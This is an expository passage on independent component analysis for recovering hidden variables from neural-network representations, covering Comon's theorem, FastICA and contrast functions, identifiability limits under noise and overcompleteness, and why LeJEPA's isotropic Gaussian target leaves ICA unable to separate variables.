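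The conditions on the hidden variables exclude cases in which the data don't contain enough information to recover them. A constant variable only shifts the representation, so its column of A has no effect on the variation in the data. Rotating two independent Gaussians of equal variance doesn't change their joint distribution, so the data can't distinguish the original variables from a rotated version. A single Gaussian variable is allowed, because mixing it with a non-Gaussian variable creates detectable dependence. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) presents the limit of one Gaussian as necessary and sufficient, and notes that the result extends to mixtures with more observed coordinates than hidden variables, provided the mixing matrix has full rank. Trained networks often have these extra coordinates, in which case some eigenvalues of the covariance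 matrix are zero and whitening keeps only the directions in which the representation varies.

The proof relies on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in the early 1950s. If two linear combinations of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) attributes the "somewhat curious" condition about Gaussians in Comon's result to this theorem.

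Suppose the coordinates of Qs are pairwise independent and some hidden variable appears in two of them. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, that variable is Gaussian. At most one hidden variable is Gaussian, so each of the others appears in only one coordinate. The columns of the orthogonal matrix Q have length 1, so each of these variables has weight +1 or −1 in its coordinate. The columns are also perpendicular, so no two of these variables share a coordinate. This leaves only one coordinate for the remaining variable, so Q is a signed permutation matrix.

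The Darmois–Skitovich theorem itself has a short proof in the case of two variables rotated by 45 degrees. It uses the characteristic function of a variable x, the average of e^(iux) as a function of u, which determines the distribution of x. Let f₁ and f₂ be the logarithms of the characteristic functions of s₁ and s₂. These logarithms add when independent variables add. If s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are independent, then for all small u and v

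f₁(u + v) + f₂(u − v) = g(u) + k(v),

where g and k are the corresponding logarithms for the sum and the difference. Increasing u and v by the same small amount leaves u − v unchanged, so subtracting the original equation from the new one eliminates f₂. Next, increasing u alone and subtracting eliminates the function of v. Increasing v alone and subtracting eliminates the function of u. What remains is a third difference of f₁, and it is zero everywhere near the origin. A smooth function with this property is a polynomial of degree at most 2, and only Gaussians have a characteristic function whose logarithm is such a polynomial (counting a constant as a Gaussian with zero variance). Hence s₁ is Gaussian, and the same argument applies to s₂.

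With n variables, Garrote-López and Stephenson eliminate the functions one at a time in the same way. The polynomial can then have a degree as high as n, so they need a theorem by Marcinkiewicz that rules out degrees above 2 for any probability distribution. If two variables enter both combinations in the same proportion, each subtraction removes both together, and the argument proves only that a weighted sum of the two is Gaussian. But by a theorem of Cramér, independent variables with a Gaussian sum are themselves Gaussian.

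In their review of identifiability, Hyvärinen and colleagues give a different proof for variables with smooth densities, which makes the role of the Gaussian easier to see. If the outputs are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one function per output, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal at every point. This matrix also equals QDQᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D contains the second derivatives of the hidden variables' log-densities. For a Gaussian this second derivative is constant. For any other smooth density it varies, so there is a point at which all the diagonal entries of D are different. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of unit eigenvectors, up to order and sign. The columns of Q and the coordinate axes are both such sets, so Q is a signed permutation matrix. If all the variables were Gaussian with unit variance, D would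 be a multiple of the identity and any orthogonal Q would satisfy the equation.

### Why the least Gaussian directions are the hidden variables

Comon's theorem guarantees that independent outputs are the right ones, but an algorithm also needs a quantity to optimise. The natural choice is the mutual information between the outputs, which is zero when they are independent and positive otherwise. It equals the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

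I(y₁, …, y_n) = H(y₁) + … + H(y_n) − H(y).

For variables with densities, rotating the data doesn't change the joint entropy, so minimising the mutual information between the outputs means minimising the sum of their separate entropies. All the outputs have variance 1, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. The amount by which an output's entropy falls short of the Gaussian value is its negentropy, J, which measures how far the output is from Gaussian. Minimising mutual information is therefore equivalent to maximising J(y₁) + … + J(y_n).

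The central limit theorem gives a common intuition for this result. Sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture of hidden variables should be more Gaussian than the variables themselves. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this is strictly true only if the variables have the same distribution. For instance, adding a little of a binary variable to a Gaussian one makes it less Gaussian. The entropy argument avoids this problem because it concerns the total over all outputs.

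For kurtosis, a direct calculation leads to a similar conclusion. If an output has weights a₁, …, a_n on the hidden variables, with squares that sum to 1, its excess kurtosis is

a₁⁴k₁ + … + a_n⁴k_n,

where k_j is the excess kurtosis of hidden variable j. When the squares of several numbers add up to 1, their fourth powers add up to less than 1, unless one number is ±1 and the rest are zero. The absolute kurtosis of a mixture is therefore always below that of the most extreme hidden variable, as Forré proves. The global maximum gives only that one variable. However, the other variables with nonzero kurtosis are local maxima, and an algorithm can find them one after another by searching in directions perpendicular to those it already has.

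### FastICA step by step

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja describe in their tutorial, is a widely used algorithm for this search. It works as follows.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean.
2. Whiten the data to obtain z.
3. Choose a random direction w of length 1. The output in this direction is w · z.
4. Replace w with E[z g(w · z)] − E[g′(w · z)] w, where g is the derivative of the chosen measure of non-Gaussianity and g′ is the derivative of g.
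5. Subtract from w its components along any directions already found, and rescale it to length 1.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until w stops changing, apart from its sign. Then start again at step 3 for the next direction.

The formula in step 4 is an approximate form of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to find an optimum. Newton's method normally inverts an n × n matrix containing the average of zzᵀg′(w · z). Hyvärinen and Oja replace this average with the average of zzᵀ times the average of g′(w · z). Since z is white, the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix, so inverting the matrix becomes division by a number. The algorithm has no step size to choose.

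For kurtosis, g(u) = u³. If we write the output as a₁s₁ + … + a_ns_n, step 4 replaces each weight a_j with k_j a_j³. Cubing makes small weights shrink much faster than large ones.

In the whitened binary example, z₁ = (s₁ + 5s₂)/√26 and z₂ = (5s₁ − s₂)/√26. Starting with equal weights on z₁ and z₂ gives the output 0.83s₁ + 0.55s₂, where the ratio of the weight on s₂ to the weight on s₁ is 0.67. Both hidden variables have an excess kurtosis of −2, so each update cubes this ratio, giving 0.30, then 0.026, then 0.00002. After three updates, the output is the position of the object with almost no contribution from the lamp. The factor −2 flips the sign each time, which is why step 6 ignores signs. If the weights on s₁ and s₂ were exactly equal at the start, they would stay equal, but in practice a random start or sampling error makes them unequal.

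The algorithm has found the direction w = (1, 5)/√26. The only perpendicular direction is (5, −1)/√26, which gives the lamp. Combining each direction with the whitening matrix gives the weights to apply to the original representation, (−1/4, 3/4) and (1/2, −1/2). These are the rows of the unmixing matrix found earlier by solving the equations for h₁ and h₂ by hand with A known.

When FastICA finds directions one at a time, any error in the first affects all the later ones. A symmetric version updates all n directions in parallel. After each update, it makes the directions perpendicular by replacing their matrix B with (BBᵀ)^(−1/2)B, which treats them all equally.

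With a real network, the first step yields only an approximately linear mixture, so ICA's assumptions don't hold exactly. Nelson and colleagues show that a small departure from a distance-preserving map does not substantially change the components, as long as the best rotation is clearly better than the alternatives. They also note that FastICA generally converges well in practice, even on data that violate its assumptions, although convergence is not guaranteed in general. Because FastICA returns non-Gaussian directions for data of any kind, its convergence is not evidence that independent hidden variables exist.

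### Kurtosis and its alternatives

In an ICA algorithm, the measure of non-Gaussianity is called the contrast function. Negentropy has the best theoretical justification, but calculating it requires estimating each output's density. Entropy also doesn't help find the axes in the binary example. At almost every angle, y₁ takes four different values and determines both hidden variables, so the mutual information between y₁ and y₂ is 2 bits. It drops to 1 bit at exactly 45 degrees and to zero on the axes. Because it is constant between those angles, a search can't use it to choose which way to turn. Kurtosis changes smoothly with the angle, so a search can follow it to the axes from any starting point except exactly 45 degrees.

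The main weakness of kurtosis is its sensitivity to outliers. Suppose 999 of 1,000 values have the moments of a standard Gaussian and one value is 10. That single value raises the excess kurtosis from about zero to nearly 8. In a large sample of representations, a few unusual inputs could determine which direction the algorithm selects.

Hyvärinen and Oja recommend contrast functions built from a function G that grows more slowly. The contrast is the squared difference between the average of G over the output and its average for a Gaussian. Their choices include G(u) = log cosh u, which grows roughly in proportion to |u| for large values, and G(u) = −exp(−u²/2), which levels off. In the sample above, the outlier adds only about 0.009 to the average of log cosh u, which is about 0.37 for a Gaussian.

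Excess kurtosis can also be zero for a variable that is far from Gaussian. Forré's example is a variable that is zero with probability 2/3 and takes the values a and −a with probability 1/6 each. Comon's theorem allows this variable, but an algorithm that uses only kurtosis can't separate a mixture of two such variables. The log cosh function does distinguish this variable from a Gaussian, but *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (Jha, Besserve and Buchholz, 2026) points out that every standard contrast function fails for some distributions. Methods based on maximum likelihood require an assumption about the hidden variables' distributions. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, knowing whether each variable has positive or negative excess kurtosis is enough, but a wrong assumption gives completely wrong results.

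Jha and colleagues propose a contrast function that is zero only for a Gaussian. It sorts the output values, pairs them in order with the values expected from a sorted Gaussian sample, and averages the squared differences. This average is the squared Wasserstein distance between the output and a Gaussian. They prove that a mixture's distance is always below the weighted average of the hidden variables' distances, with weights a_j². In their simulations, the resulting algorithm outperformed methods based on the standard contrast functions.

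The new contrast function is particularly accurate for variables that take single values with positive probability, such as binary variables. For these variables, it has a sharp peak at the correct direction, and Jha and colleagues prove that the estimated direction is exactly right with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. In the binary example, the distance drops from 0.40 on the axes to 0.26 at 10 degrees, while the excess kurtosis only changes from −2 to −1.88.

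The same example also shows an acknowledged drawback, false local maxima. The distance falls to a minimum of 0.14 near 31 degrees and then rises to 0.20 at 45 degrees. A search that starts at 40 degrees therefore climbs to 45 degrees and stops at the worst possible mixture, whereas a search using kurtosis would return to an axis. Running the search from several starting points and keeping the best result reduces this risk.

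### Principal components and sparse dictionaries

Principal component analysis (PCA) decorrelates the data by finding perpendicular directions in which they vary most. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle note in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that requiring full independence removes the freedom to rotate the components.

In the example with variances of 13 and 5, the first principal component is 2.73s₁ + 3.10s₂, an almost even mixture of position and brightness. PCA cannot separate the two because its directions must be perpendicular, and the columns of the mixing matrix, (2, 2) and (3, 1), are only 27 degrees apart. The first component accounts for 95% of the variance, but recovering two hidden variables requires both components. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend dropping directions with very small variance during whitening to reduce noise and overfitting. This is safe only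 if those directions contain nothing but noise, and a network can store an important variable at a small scale.

Hyvärinen and colleagues regard sparse dictionary learning, the alternative second step from earlier, as very similar to ICA, except that it allows noise and usually has more directions than the representation has coordinates. With extra directions, no matrix can recover the hidden variables, even if the mixing matrix is known exactly. For example, two equations with three unknowns have infinitely many solutions, so the method needs sparsity to choose among them.

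The two methods tend to favour the same directions when the hidden variables are independent and usually zero, but they disagree on the binary example. Neither hidden variable is ever zero there, so the correct axes are not sparse. At 45 degrees, the outputs are the sum and difference of position and brightness, and one of them is always zero. A method that looks for the sparsest pair of perpendicular axes would therefore choose 45 degrees.

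## What independence leaves undetermined

Comon's theorem covers an exactly linear, noiseless mixture with at least as many dimensions as hidden variables and at most one Gaussian variable. Even then, ICA cannot recover the order, sign, scale or offset of the variables, but these losses matter little. The losses are more serious when several variables are Gaussian, when there are more variables than dimensions, or when the representation is noisy or only roughly linear.

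### Order, sign, scale and offset

Forré writes all four ambiguities as one identity. For any permutation matrix P, any invertible diagonal matrix Λ and any constant vector c,

As + b = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹(s − c)) + (Ac + b).

The right-hand side is also a linear mixture of independent variables, and it gives the same representation for every image, so more data can't distinguish the two mixtures. Even with every mean set to 0 and every variance to 1, n variables allow n! × 2ⁿ solutions, which is 8 for two variables and 3,840 for five.

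An ICA output therefore has no name or units. If the first output is 2 for some image, some quantity is two standard deviations from its average over the images analysed. Once someone recognises the quantity as the object's position, two images with known, different positions are enough to convert the output to centimetres. The zero point and the unit depend on the dataset, so a user analysing new images should keep the original mean and unmixing matrix rather than run ICA again.

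The fifth output of one model need not match the fifth output of another. Researchers can match outputs without labels by passing the same images through both models, correlating every output of one with every output of the other, pairing the outputs with the strongest correlations, and flipping signs where a correlation is negative. If a variable has a lopsided distribution, they can also set its sign so that the longer tail is positive.

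Skipping this step can cause errors. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* points out that if two runs extract different concepts, the same change to a concept produces different changes in the network. Adding 1 to the first output might move the object to the right in one model and dim the lamp in another. Matching outputs prevents this when the models' outputs differ only in order and sign, but not when one model's outputs are mixtures of the other's.

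### Several Gaussian variables

Two independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and unit variance have the joint density

p(s₁, s₂) = exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2) / 2π.

If the hidden variables s are independent standard Gaussians, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so it is the same after any rotation. For any rotation Q, h = As = (AQᵀ)(Qs). The rotated variables Qs are also independent standard Gaussians, so A and AQᵀ fit the data equally well.

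Unequal variances don't help recover independent Gaussian variables, because jointly Gaussian variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. If s₁ has variance 1 and s₂ has variance 4, the combinations s₁ + s₂ and 4s₁ − s₂ have covariance 4 − 4 = 0, so they are independent too.

When several hidden variables are Gaussian, ICA can't separate them from each other, but it can still recover the non-Gaussian ones. Suppose a scene has a uniformly distributed object position s₁, a Gaussian lamp brightness s₂ and a Gaussian camera height s₃. Whitening gives z = Qs, and ICA rotates z until its outputs are independent. As in the proof of Comon's theorem, one output then contains only the position. The other two are some rotation of brightness and camera height, and the data do not determine which rotation. More generally, Forré states that if a column of the mixing matrix in one solution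 isn't proportional to any column in another solution, the variable for that column must be Gaussian.

A user can still read the position and change it without affecting the lamp or the camera. The user also knows the plane containing the two Gaussian variables, so they can remove both together or use s₂² + s₃² to measure how unusual the pair is. But if a point moves within that plane, the user can't tell whether the lamp or the camera changed.

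FastICA gives no warning of this. A finite sample is never exactly Gaussian, so the algorithm finds two directions in the plane that look slightly less Gaussian than the others and returns them as if they were hidden variables. Running it separately on each half of the data exposes the problem, because the position direction appears both times while the other two change. The next section covers LeJEPA, a training method that pushes the whole representation towards a Gaussian distribution.

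### More hidden variables than dimensions

Three non-Gaussian variables of unit variance can share a representation with only two coordinates:

h₁ = s₁ + s₃ and h₂ = s₂ + s₃.

Adding any number to s₁ and s₂ and subtracting it from s₃ leaves the representation unchanged, so a single observation can't determine all three.

The columns of the mixing matrix, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), can still be identified from many observations. If each variable is usually near zero and occasionally large, a plot of the representations has three arms, one along each column. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* cites a 2004 result by Eriksson and Koivunen that, if none of the variables is Gaussian, the columns are identifiable exactly when no two are parallel. Variables with parallel columns always appear as a single weighted sum, so the data cannot separate them.

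A user who knows the columns can change a variable without being able to recover its value. Adding (1, 1) to the representation raises s₃ by one unit and leaves s₁ and s₂ unchanged, but no weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ isolates s₃, and the best one explains only two thirds of its variance. If n independent variables share m dimensions, the best weighted sums explain, on average, a fraction m/n of each variable's variance. A nonlinear decoder can do better if the variables take few values. When all three are −1 or +1, the eight hidden states produce seven different representations, because only (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) produce the same one.

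Ordinary ICA isn't designed for this case. Whitening places the three columns along axes 60 degrees apart, while FastICA looks for two perpendicular directions. Kurtosis can't reveal the axes either, because if each variable has excess kurtosis k, the excess kurtosis is k/2 in every direction. For example, h₁ has variance 2 and excess kurtosis (k + k)/2² = k/2, and the sum h₁ + h₂ = s₁ + s₂ + 2s₃ has variance 6 and excess kurtosis (k + k + 16k)/6² = k/2. Methods that use higher moments can find the axes.

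The usual allowance of one Gaussian variable can also fail. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* gives an example with the same mixing matrix. Let e₁ and e₂ be exponential variables and r₁ and r₂ standard Gaussians, all independent, and suppose the observations are

h₁ = e₁ + r₁ + r₂ and h₂ = e₂ + 2r₂.

In one explanation, the hidden variables are e₁ + r₁, e₂ and r₂, with the Gaussian r₂ acting along (1, 2). In another, they are e₁, e₂ − r₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂, with the Gaussian r₁ + r₂ acting along (1, 1). The variables are independent in both, because r₁ + r₂ and r₂ − r₁ are independent Gaussians. Only the Gaussian variable's column differs between the two explanations.

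This problem becomes less pressing in higher dimensions. The paper proves that for almost every mixing matrix with m rows, the columns can still be identified when one variable is Gaussian, provided there are at most m(m − 1)/2 variables in total. For a representation with 768 coordinates, that allows 294,528 variables. Identifying the columns doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of the variables, however. With that many variables, the best weighted sums of the coordinates would explain about 0.3% of the variance in an average variable.

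### Noise

A trained network usually computes the same representation for the same image each time, so noise has to come from elsewhere, such as the camera sensor or many small influences that the user doesn't count as hidden variables. The effect of this noise depends on where it enters.

In the simplest case, each hidden variable has its own independent Gaussian noise, so h = A(s + ε). Pandeva and Forré (2022) use this model in *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* because it gives an explicit formula for the likelihood of their data. The noisy variables s + ε are independent, so whitening and ICA work as usual, but each output is a hidden variable plus its noise. If the noise has variance σ², whitening divides each output by √(1 + σ²). The excess kurtosis falls from k to k/(1 + σ²)², which is a quarter of its original value when the noise is as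 strong as the signal.

Noise added directly to the representation's coordinates can disrupt whitening. In the running example, h₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and h₂ = 2s₁ + s₂ have variances of 13 and 5. Independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate raises these to 14 and 6. Whitening with the new covariance matrix leaves the axes of position and brightness about 71 degrees apart instead of 90, so no pair of perpendicular directions can match both. A user who knows the noise covariance can subtract it first. Otherwise, methods based on fourth-order cumulants, which are zero for Gaussian noise, can help. Forré proves that the columns of the non-Gaussian variables remain identifiable whatever the covariance of the Gaussian noise.

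Even when the columns of the mixing matrix are known, individual observations remain noisy, and the distribution of the hidden variable can be ambiguous. Suppose an output that measures a lamp's brightness clusters around two values, with a Gaussian spread around each. The lamp may have exactly two settings, recorded with noise, or its brightness may itself fluctuate around two levels. Both possibilities give the same distribution of outputs. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* describes the choice as a trade-off between measurement uncertainty and natural variability.

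One way to decide what counts as noise is to assume that a hidden variable contains no Gaussian part. Forré shows that this holds for every bounded variable, such as a position on a table, and for the Laplace distribution. With this assumption, the distributions of the hidden variables and the noise are both identifiable.

A second set of measurements can replace the assumption. Pandeva and Forré prove that two datasets with some hidden variables in common and separate noise determine both the noise level and the distributions. For example, if a shared variable has noise of variance σ² in both datasets, the correlation between its two noisy copies is 1/(1 + σ²), so a correlation of 0.8 means that σ² is 0.25. The exact value of the variable for each observation remains uncertain.

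### How many dimensions to keep

Whitening drops unused dimensions when there is no noise, because their variance is zero. Noise gives these dimensions a small positive variance, which whitening scales up to one. Whitening multiplies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100, which gives it the same weight as the object's position.

If the extra directions contain only Gaussian noise, they behave like additional Gaussian variables and do no harm with unlimited data. But in a finite sample, every extra dimension makes ICA more likely to find a direction that looks non-Gaussian by chance. When there are almost as many dimensions as observations, some direction separates a single observation from all the others, which have nearly identical values there. The excess kurtosis in that direction is very large because of that one observation.

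Keeping too few dimensions, by contrast, discards combinations of the hidden variables. Reducing three variables to two dimensions therefore usually leaves each output a mixture of variables, as in the previous example. More data can compensate for a few unnecessary dimensions but not for missing ones, which is a reason to keep more dimensions when there are many observations.

### Errors in the linear mixture

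Real training achieves linear recovery only approximately. Nelson and colleagues calculate how much whitening and ICA can enlarge the error. Suppose that an invertible matrix maps one network's representation to within a distance ε of another's for every input. Their Theorem 2 states that after whitening and ICA, the two sets of outputs agree, up to order and sign, to within

Kε + K′ε²,

where K and K′ don't depend on ε. For small errors, halving ε roughly halves the bound. A version with the true hidden state in place of the second network bounds the error in recovering the hidden variables, under the stronger assumptions described earlier.

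The constants come from two steps. If the matrix between the networks is a rotation, whitening enlarges the error by at most

C = (1 + a²/λ)/√λ,

where a is the greatest length of any representation and λ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices. The factor 1/√λ appears because whitening stretches the direction with the least variance, including any error in it. The term a²/λ appears because errors also change the covariance matrix, and hence the whitening itself. With a = 10, reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 raises C from 101 to about 100,000. A matrix that stretches some directions much more than others makes C larger still.

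The ICA step then finds a slightly different rotation for each network. Adding this effect gives a total error of at most

Cε + Δ[L₂(Δ + Cε) + L₁√D]Cε/μ.

Here D is the number of coordinates and Δ is the greatest length of a whitened representation. L₁ and L₂ are the greatest slope and curvature of the contrast function. The terms proportional to ε make up K, and the ε² term gives K′ = L₂ΔC²/μ. (The published formula for K omits the initial Cε, which is usually much smaller than the rest.)

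Another reason to avoid kurtosis is that it uses u⁴, which has a slope of 4,000 at u = 10, whereas the slope and curvature of log cosh u never exceed 1.

The remaining constant, μ, measures how sharply the total contrast falls when the outputs rotate away from the optimum. For two variables with the same excess kurtosis k, a rotation by a small angle t lowers the total absolute kurtosis by about 4|k|t². For variables with an excess kurtosis of 0.1, the peak is therefore one twentieth as sharp as for binary variables, and the bound on the error from this step is 20 times larger. With two Gaussian variables, μ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

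For large networks, the bound is too loose to give a numerical guarantee. The average squared length of a representation is the sum of the eigenvalues, so a² is at least Dλ and C is at least (1 + D)/√λ. Whitened representations have an average squared length of D, so Δ is at least √D. With D = 768, the log cosh contrast and λ = μ = 1, K is more than a million. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors may be far smaller. The theorem also assumes that both ICA runs reach corresponding optima, and a run that stops at a different local maximum can return quite different outputs.

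### Nearly Gaussian variables

A variable that is only slightly non-Gaussian meets the condition of Comon's theorem, but recovering it can require a great deal of data. In a Gaussian sample of n observations, the measured excess kurtosis varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(24/n). For the true excess kurtosis to be twice this standard deviation, n has to be about 10,000 if the true value is 0.1 and about a million if it is 0.01. Noise as strong as the signal divides the kurtosis by 4 and so multiplies the required sample by 16.

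*Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg, 2014) studies the problem without relying on kurtosis. In its model, each hidden variable comes from a Gaussian distribution with probability 1 − β and from some other fixed distribution with probability β. The paper compares two mixing matrices A and B with AAᵀ = BBᵀ, which whitening can't distinguish. The difference between the resulting data distributions shrinks in proportion to β, while the random error in a distribution estimated from n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If β falls faster than 1/√n as the sample grows, the difference becomes too small to detect, and only AAᵀ can be recovered. The sample therefore has to be large compared with 1/β², which is 10,000 when β is 1% and a million when it is 0.1%.

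Sokol and colleagues measure the difference between cumulative distribution functions, which gives little weight to rare extreme values. If the lamp occasionally flashes at 100 times its usual variation, a few flashes will stand out from the Gaussian cloud, all along the direction given by the lamp's column of the mixing matrix. A user could then identify that column from far fewer than 1/β² observations.

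## Gaussian hidden variables: when the first step removes what the second needs

Comon's theorem allows at most one Gaussian hidden variable, but the proof of linear recovery for LeJEPA, a recent method of training image encoders without labels, requires all of them to be Gaussian. The first step of two-step recovery can therefore succeed perfectly and still produce a linear mixture that ICA cannot separate.

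### Training on pairs of views

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related observations, such as two crops of a photograph or two nearby frames of a video. The network computes a representation of each observation, and training makes one representation predictable from the other without reconstructing pixels. Training on prediction alone allows a trivial solution called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector, making prediction perfect.

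Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, prevent collapse by prescribing the distribution of the representations. One term of their loss, the alignment term, is the average squared distance between the representations of two related views. The other, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. They chose this target because they proved that it minimises the expected error on later prediction tasks that are not known in advance.

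SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto random one-dimensional directions and compares the characteristic function of each projection with that of a standard Gaussian. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) explains that, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if its projection in every direction is a standard Gaussian. FastICA also examines one-dimensional projections, but it searches for the directions in which they look least Gaussian.

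### Why the best representation is linear

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out when this method recovers the hidden state. Their first theorem describes a world with n independent hidden variables, all standard Gaussian. The hidden state behind the second view is

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Each variable again has variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so the distribution is the same in both views. An unknown function turns s and s′ into images, and the encoder has n outputs. Among all encoders with an isotropic Gaussian representation, the alignment loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and only representations of the form h = Qs, with Q orthogonal, reach this minimum. This is linear recovery in which the mixing matrix is a rotation or reflection.

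For an output with mean zero and variance 1, the average squared distance between its values in the two views is 2 minus twice their correlation. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the functions of the hidden state that stay most correlated from one view to the next. A hidden variable s has correlation ρ. For its centred square, averaging over the noise gives

E[s′² − 1 | s] = ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1),

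so the square has correlation ρ². The product s₁s₂ also has correlation ρ², and s³ − 3s has correlation ρ³. These functions belong to a family called the Hermite polynomials, in which a member of degree k always has correlation ρᵏ and different members are uncorrelated across views. Every function with finite variance is a sum of them. If a share w_k of an output's variance has degree k, the output's correlation is

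w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

which is below ρ unless w₁ = 1. Each output of the best encoder is therefore a weighted sum of the hidden variables. Since the outputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the matrix of weights is orthogonal.

Suppose ρ = 0.95 and one output has 10% of its variance in a quadratic part. Its correlation drops only from 0.95 to 0.945, but its share of the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.1095. Another theorem in the paper turns such an excess into a bound on the recovery error. If the loss exceeds the best value for a linear encoder by δ, and the covariance matrix of the representation differs from the identity by ε, the mean squared distance between h and some rotation of s is at most

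D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

In the example, δ is 0.0095 and D is 0.1, which is exactly the share of variance in the quadratic part.

Both theorems hold if the representation's outputs are constrained only to be uncorrelated with unit variance. The outputs are then Gaussian even without the full Gaussian constraint.

### Why only Gaussian variables

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse under three conditions: the hidden variables are independent and change independently of each other; their distribution is the same in both views; and each one changes by additive noise, s′ = m(s) + η, where m is any function and η is independent of s. Under these conditions, if every encoder that minimises the alignment loss with whitened outputs is linear, the hidden variables are Gaussian.

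The proof treats the change between views as a short step of a continuous process whose random fluctuations have the same strength K everywhere. The best encoder stores the functions φ that change most slowly, and for a variable with density p these satisfy

(1/p)(K p φ′)′ = −λφ,

where primes denote derivatives and λ is the rate at which φ loses correlation. If the encoder is linear, φ(s) = s is a solution. Then φ′ = 1, and the equation reduces to (log p)′ = −λs/K. The logarithm of the density is therefore a downward parabola, as it is only for a Gaussian.

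For other distributions, the slowest function is still monotonic, so the encoder distorts the variable but preserves the order of its values. One example is a variable s that moves at random between walls at −1 and 1, although the walls break the additive-noise condition near the edges. The slowest function is sin(πs/2), which stretches the middle of the range and compresses the ends. Its correlation with s is 0.993, so the distortion can be mild.

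The converse applies only to one training objective in one class of worlds, and not to the softmax argument, which allows non-Gaussian variables. Gaussian variables are also not sufficient by themselves. Klindt and colleagues describe a variable that flips its sign at every step while it lies between −1 and 1, before the usual shrinking and noise. Its distribution stays Gaussian, but with ρ = 0.95 its correlation between views is only 0.57. The correlation of its square is still 0.90, so training would favour the square over the variable itself. A continuous process with constant noise can't make such jumps, and for these processes Gaussian variables imply the transition in the first theorem.

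A second proof in the paper covers non-Gaussian variables under a stronger constraint. It assumes that the views are almost identical and that the encoder is smooth and invertible, with a representation that has exactly the same distribution as the hidden state. The best encoder is then a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift, that leaves this distribution unchanged. If the hidden variables are independent and at most one is Gaussian, Comon's theorem implies that the rotation or reflection can only reorder the variables and flip their signs. Training towards the correct non-Gaussian distribution would therefore recover the individual variables without an ICA step, but the user would have to know that distribution in advance.

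### Simulations and a robot arm

In one simulation, Klindt and colleagues rotated each two-dimensional hidden state by an angle proportional to its length, which winds the Gaussian cloud into a spiral. The resulting observations were still isotropic Gaussian, so SIGReg alone would not push the encoder to undo the winding. Training with both terms recovered the hidden state up to a rotation, but when SIGReg had half the total weight, the encoder produced a Gaussian representation with almost no information about the hidden variables.

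They then increased the number of hidden variables from 2 to 4,096. The encoder had the same architecture as the inverse of the mixing function, so any failure had to come from training. Up to 2,048 variables, a linear map from the representation explained more than 99.9% of the hidden variables' variance, compared with 73% to 78% for a linear map from the observations. At 4,096 variables the figure fell to 66%, because a batch of 256 examples is too small to constrain the covariance matrix. Batches of 1,024 restored it to 99.9%. VICReg, an older method that constrains only variances and covariances, did equally well up to 2,048 variables, as the theory predicts.

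In experiments that varied the shape of the hidden variables' distribution, linear recovery was highest for the Gaussian. Under a covariance constraint, recovery fell sharply when the tails were heavier, but under SIGReg it stayed high over a broad range of shapes.

A more realistic test used images of Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose two joint angles are the hidden variables. In one condition, the researchers drew pairs of angles from the Gaussian model that the theorem assumes, and a linear map explained 95% of the variance when ρ was 0.9 or more. In the other condition, the pairs came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm towards targets. A linear function of the angles never explained more than half of the representation's variance. At the best spacing between pairs, eight frames, a linear probe still decoded 80% of the variance in the shoulder angle and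 78% in the wrist angle, so linear decoding again worked without linear recovery.

Klindt and colleagues present the contrast as support for the converse and advise collecting training data by exploration that resembles a random walk. But the two conditions differed in several ways. The controller's angles were not Gaussian, the wrist lost correlation roughly twice as fast as the shoulder, and the shoulder often turned past the point where different angles give the same image. The researchers also scored both encoders on images from the Gaussian condition, which put the second encoder at a disadvantage. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the shape of the distribution.

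### What remains for ICA to use

Rotating an isotropic Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, so ICA can't single out any directions in a representation with exactly this distribution, whether or not the hidden variables are Gaussian. If they are Gaussian, the representation can still be a perfect rotation of them. If they are not, the representation can't be an invertible linear mixture of them, because undoing the mixture would turn a Gaussian vector into a non-Gaussian one. The encoder must then have transformed the variables nonlinearly to fit the Gaussian target. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) describes isotropy as a symmetry assumption that treats all directions as exchangeable, but ICA works only when they are not exchangeable.

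The unknown rotation is harmless for some purposes. A planner that moves the arm to reduce the distance between the current representation and the goal's representation will choose the same actions under any rotation, because rotations preserve distances. But a user who wants to dim the lamp without moving the object needs the individual variables.

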